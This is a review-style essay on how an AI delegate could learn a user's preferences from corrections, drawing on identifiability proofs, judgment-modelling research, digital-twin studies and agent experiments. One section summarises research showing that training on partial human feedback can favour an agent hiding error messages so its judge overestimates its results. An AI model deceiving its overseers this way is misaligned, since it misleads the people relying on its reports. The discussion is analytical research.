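Other ambiguities are harmless only while circumstances stay the same. Suppose a client turns up to half the meetings they arrange. One reward function gives 2 points if the client comes and nothing if they cancel, while another gives 1 point either way. Accepting a meeting is worth 1 point on average under both, so a user would make the same choices under either. For example, they would accept if keeping the hour free were worth half a point.

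If the client starts turning up only one time in ten, accepting is worth 0.2 points under the function that rewards attendance but still 1 point under the other, so the two functions now recommend opposite decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. Wherever the chances of different outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits all the old data can give an action any value at all. Their proof assumes that rewards depend on how things turn out, which is reasonable for most users. It also covers only choices, whereas a user can resolve the ambiguity by writing "I don't mind meeting them, I mind it when they cancel."

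People who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than people who don't. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only the order of their preferences. If their mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, the frequency of those mistakes also reveals how much better one option is. But the learner would need to know exactly how the person errs and see the same choice many times, and no user will repeat the same correction that often.

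For most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examined, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the goal is only to find the best policy in an unchanged environment. Data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Corrections from before and after a job change should therefore reveal more about a user's values than the same number of corrections from one job.

### Values and mistakes

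These results assume that the learner knows how a person's values lead to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The table lists four explanations for why a user might postpone a meeting with their accountant every time it comes up.

| What the user values | How they choose | What they will do next time | What would serve their values |
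|---|---|---|---|
| Free time over tidy accounts | Sensibly | Postpone | Postponing |
| Tidy accounts over free time | They put off unpleasant tasks | Postpone | Keeping the meeting |
| Tidy accounts over free time | They always pick what is worst for them | Postpone | Keeping the meeting |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Postpone | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. So even a delegate that could predict every choice the user will ever make could not rule out any reward function from those choices alone.

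Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanation that a person values nothing and acts by habit needs little more than a description of their behaviour. An explanation in which the person pursues their goals needs only two minus signs to become one in which they pursue the exact opposite, badly. A realistic explanation has to specify each of the person's biases and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the explanation would have to include that difference.

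The proof that absurd explanations are simple holds for any reasonable programming language. The claim that realistic ones are more complex is an informal argument, because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic". The claim seems plausible, and if it is true, a learner needs assumptions about what people tend to value and what counts as a sensible choice, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree.

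A delegate might assume that a user's considered remarks about their choices are better evidence of their preferences than the choices themselves. If the user says "Stop letting me put this off", the delegate would then have reason to treat the earlier postponements as mistakes. The assumption could be wrong, since another user might say the same thing out of guilt and be glad of the time that postponing frees up. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that people's judgements of their own rationality depend on their culture and on how the question is worded. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

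### Outcomes the user cannot see

A user can react only to the part of a delegate's work that they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a judge who sees some evidence of what an agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula according to the average reward under that belief.

A learner that wrongly assumes the judge saw everything will learn what looks good to the judge. In one example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the judge reads a clean log optimistically, training favours hiding the errors. In another, the judge is too suspicious of short logs, and training favours filling them with detail nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if training makes the agent's behaviour worse in this way, the agent must either make the judge overestimate its results more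 often or give up some real value to make the judge underestimate them less.

A learner that knows exactly what the judge sees and believes can still be stuck. Suppose the delegate declines invitations for the user, who sees only the word "declined" and thinks there is an 80% chance that the message was friendly and a 20% chance that it was curt. Their reaction depends on

0.8 × r(friendly) + 0.2 × r(curt)

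This is zero whether a friendly message is worth 1 point and a curt one −4, or a friendly message is worth −1 and a curt one 4. The delegate therefore can't learn which kind of message the user wants from reactions to the word "declined", however many it sees, and here the answer affects what it should do.

In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, a learner that accounted for the judge's limited view found the best behaviour three times, while an ordinary learner never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which behaviour was best. The simulations used comparisons rather than corrections, but a user who corrects a delegate has the same limited view. In the example, the delegate could resolve the ambiguity by showing the user the messages it sends.

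### Whether the delegate needs the values

However, a delegate may not need to know its user's values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between imitating someone and understanding them. Inferred preferences can be useful for imitation even if they are wrong, but they must be right if the aim is to know what the person wants. A delegate that decides as its user would is mostly imitating. All four explanations of the accountant meeting predict another postponement, so the delegate can postpone it without choosing between them.

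This works well for familiar decisions. In a new situation the delegate has no behaviour to imitate, and the explanations start to lead to different predictions. Suppose the accountant offers to settle everything by email in ten minutes. A user who was protecting their free time would accept, while one who puts off unpleasant tasks might ignore the email too. The user may also not want the delegate to copy their procrastination.

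Another reply is that the proofs allow explanations nobody would take seriously. Language models have read much text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so they presumably start with many of the normative assumptions that people share. These assumptions should rule out the explanation that a user wants the opposite of everything they choose. They are less help in deciding whether a particular user is busy or procrastinating, and a delegate that relies on what is typical may misjudge someone unusual. Skalse and Abate expect every usable model of how preferences lead to behaviour to be somewhat wrong. They cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

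### What a hundred uncorrected decisions prove

If the delegate only has to predict choices, we can ask how much a clean record proves. Suppose it has made 100 independent decisions without a correction. Let e be the share of decisions it gets wrong, and d the chance that the user notices and corrects a wrong one. The chance of seeing no corrections is then (1 − d·e)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

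e = (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) / d ≈ 0.03 / d

| Share of errors the user corrects | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3% |
| Half | 6% |
| 38%, the rate for planted mistakes in the study by Zheng and colleagues, without questions | 8% |
| 13.6%, the rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of approvals | 22% |

The delegate can't work out d from the lack of corrections. The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, but accepting the same team meeting five days in a row is closer to one decision than to five.

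The bound applies only to future requests that resemble past ones. A kind of request that makes up 2% of the total has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 decisions. If it hasn't appeared, the record gives no information about how the delegate will handle it.

A delegate could get better evidence by occasionally asking what the user would do before revealing its own choice. If the two choices match in all of 50 such checks, the upper bound on the delegate's error rate is about 6%, the same as for 100 uncorrected decisions when the user catches half the errors. The checks don't depend on how closely the user reads the calendar, and the delegate's proposal can't influence the user's answer. The delegate could also use some of the checks to ask about rare kinds of request.

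### Predicting a judge from past decisions

Psychologists were predicting individuals' decisions long before language models existed. In a method called policy capturing, a person judges many cases, each described by the same few numerical measures. Researchers then use regression to find the weights on those measures that best reproduce the person's judgements.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. He modelled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of those scores. For a typical psychologist, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the psychologist's own. According to Goldberg, a decade of research had shown that such models often predict a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeated judgements would.

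The models were also slightly better than the psychologists at identifying psychosis. The typical model's ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. A formula shows where the difference came from:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how well the weights reproduce the judge's ratings, and Rₑ how well the best possible weights predict the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. If the weights replace the judge, accuracy becomes G·Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. C was only 0.08, so the part of the psychologists' judgement that the weights missed did little to predict the diagnoses. Much of it was presumably noise from tiredness, boredom and distraction, which don't affect a model. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists'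 ratings, most of the noise cancelled out and the model lost its advantage.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. On average, the predictions of linear models of people's judgements correlated 0.80 with the judgements themselves. Accuracy averaged 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the models. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found that the models look even more successful after adjusting for flaws in measurement.

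This suggests that a few weights can reproduce much of how someone decides familiar cases. But the researchers had already chosen the relevant numbers and had the person's judgement of every case. A calendar delegate has to discover which features matter, mostly from the cases where the user objected. When its model mispredicts the user, it also has no outside standard, comparable to a diagnosis, to show whether the user was distracted or had a preference that the weights can't express.

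Good predictions are also weak evidence that a model's weights are right. Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that models with crude weights, even equal ones, can outperform clinical intuition. A delegate that only needs to predict the user's decisions can therefore use roughly correct weights, but those weights may not show how much each consideration matters to the user.

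### Predicting people from interviews

Language models can work from far richer information than 11 scores. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers. The table shows how often its predictions matched the person's own answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

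| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Their interview | 69.4% |
| Their interview and their other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Their own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation scored 92% of what people scored when they repeated the survey. An earlier version of the study reported 85% on this kind of measure. Giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%, so a score of 92% means that the interview and survey closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

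A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so people's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on the model's accuracy. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Goldberg's models had this same advantage over the psychologists.

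With a random fifth of the interview, the simulation still scored 67.1%, keeping about three quarters of the full interview's gain over demographics. But more information didn't help with the economic games, where people had to share money or trust someone with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when something is at stake. The games are probably the more relevant test for a delegate that spends its user's money.

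### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested predictions in newer situations. Their participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers made each participant a "digital twin", a language model with all of that person's answers in its prompt. Participants and twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

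Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance expressed as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people on the same question.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
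| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding 500 answers to the demographics made no significant difference to accuracy but raised the correlation by about a third. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Given the 500 answers as well, it might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the second pair of answers shows which person feels less in control.

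A delegate can also predict a user's decision correctly without having learned anything about that user. If eight of ten users would accept a Sunday meeting, a delegate that accepts for everyone is right 80% of the time. Much of what looks like knowledge of a user may be knowledge of people in general. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, for example, seeing a person's earlier choices improved an agent's predictions by only nine percentage points.

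A correlation between a model's answers and one person's answers can overstate how well the model captures that person's preferences, because most people agree about which options are attractive. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found medium to large correlations of this kind over 17 tasks, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. The models' accuracy was 68–72%. A fair test of a delegate should therefore concentrate on decisions where its user differs from the typical user, since a generic delegate would get the others right anyway.

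The two main studies differ on how closely the simulations reflected the individual. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues' simulations, when given the interview and survey, agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Park's team used a stronger model, but they predicted attitudes partly from other attitudes, while Peng's team tested new tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a stronger model would help in new situations.

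### Satisfied users

When a delegate's performance is hard to measure, an easy substitute is to ask its user whether it did well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent had a $100 budget and an interview of less than ten minutes to work from, and never consulted its user during the week of trading. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

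A delegate can know what its user likes and still make a decision the user would never make. One agent bought its user exactly the snowboard he already owned. The agent had evidently judged his taste well, but his decision policy also depended on what he already had, and someone who owns a snowboard usually doesn't want a second identical one.

Anthropic also ran markets in which some agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and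 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were enthusiastic volunteers, and the weaker agents did worse because they bargained poorly, not because they misunderstood their users. But a user who can't tell that their agent sold a bike for $27 too little may also miss subtler mistakes the agent makes about what they want.

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, directly compared people's satisfaction with their agents to the agents' fidelity. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it in an interview. The person then answered three test questions and saw how their agent had answered. If the answers differed too much, the system updated the description from the person's comments and tried again. Afterwards,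 people and agents separately answered a new set of questions.

Ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, and one more somewhat agreed. On the new questions, the agents ranged from taking their person's side every time to almost never doing so. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents always took one, often strongly. The agents did best on questions where most people agreed. One question was about a topic the interviews hadn't covered, slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on it, the agent was the one in favour.

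A correction could also go too far. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, and the researcher had to add this explicitly before the agent would agree. The agent then opposed a later proposal that involved such tariffs, but the participant was neutral on it.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People had watched their corrections improve the agent on a few questions, but couldn't see where else it was wrong. Some also found the agent's answer better than their own and moved towards it, which may happen whenever a conversation helps form a preference. The sample was tiny, and Fell used only one model. People's views on unfamiliar energy schemes may also shift from one week to the next, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the study shows that people can be very satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them, so their satisfaction doesn't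 measure how faithfully it represents their views.

### Recovery from corrections alone

None of the studies cited here measures how much of a real person's decision policy a delegate can recover from corrections alone. Goldberg's models used every judgement, and the simulations by Park's and Peng's teams used interviews or questionnaires. Fell's agents learned from corrections, but only after a survey had supplied most of the description. *PEARL* came close to measuring this with a year of calendar feedback, but its users were simulated and gave feedback on every decision. *TellOnce* and *ProcessPrefBench* mainly test whether an agent follows preferences that someone has already identified.

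A suitable study could give people a delegate that starts with no information about them and learns only when they object. After some months, the researchers would stop it from learning and have each person decide a set of new requests without seeing the delegate's choices. Some requests should resemble earlier ones and others should be of new kinds. The researchers could then measure how often the delegate's choices match the person's, and compare that with how often a generic delegate's choices match and how often the person gives the same answers a few weeks later. They would also need to record which of the delegate's decisions each person had looked at, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a preference was impossible to learn from corrections or the person had never seen the delegate get it wrong.
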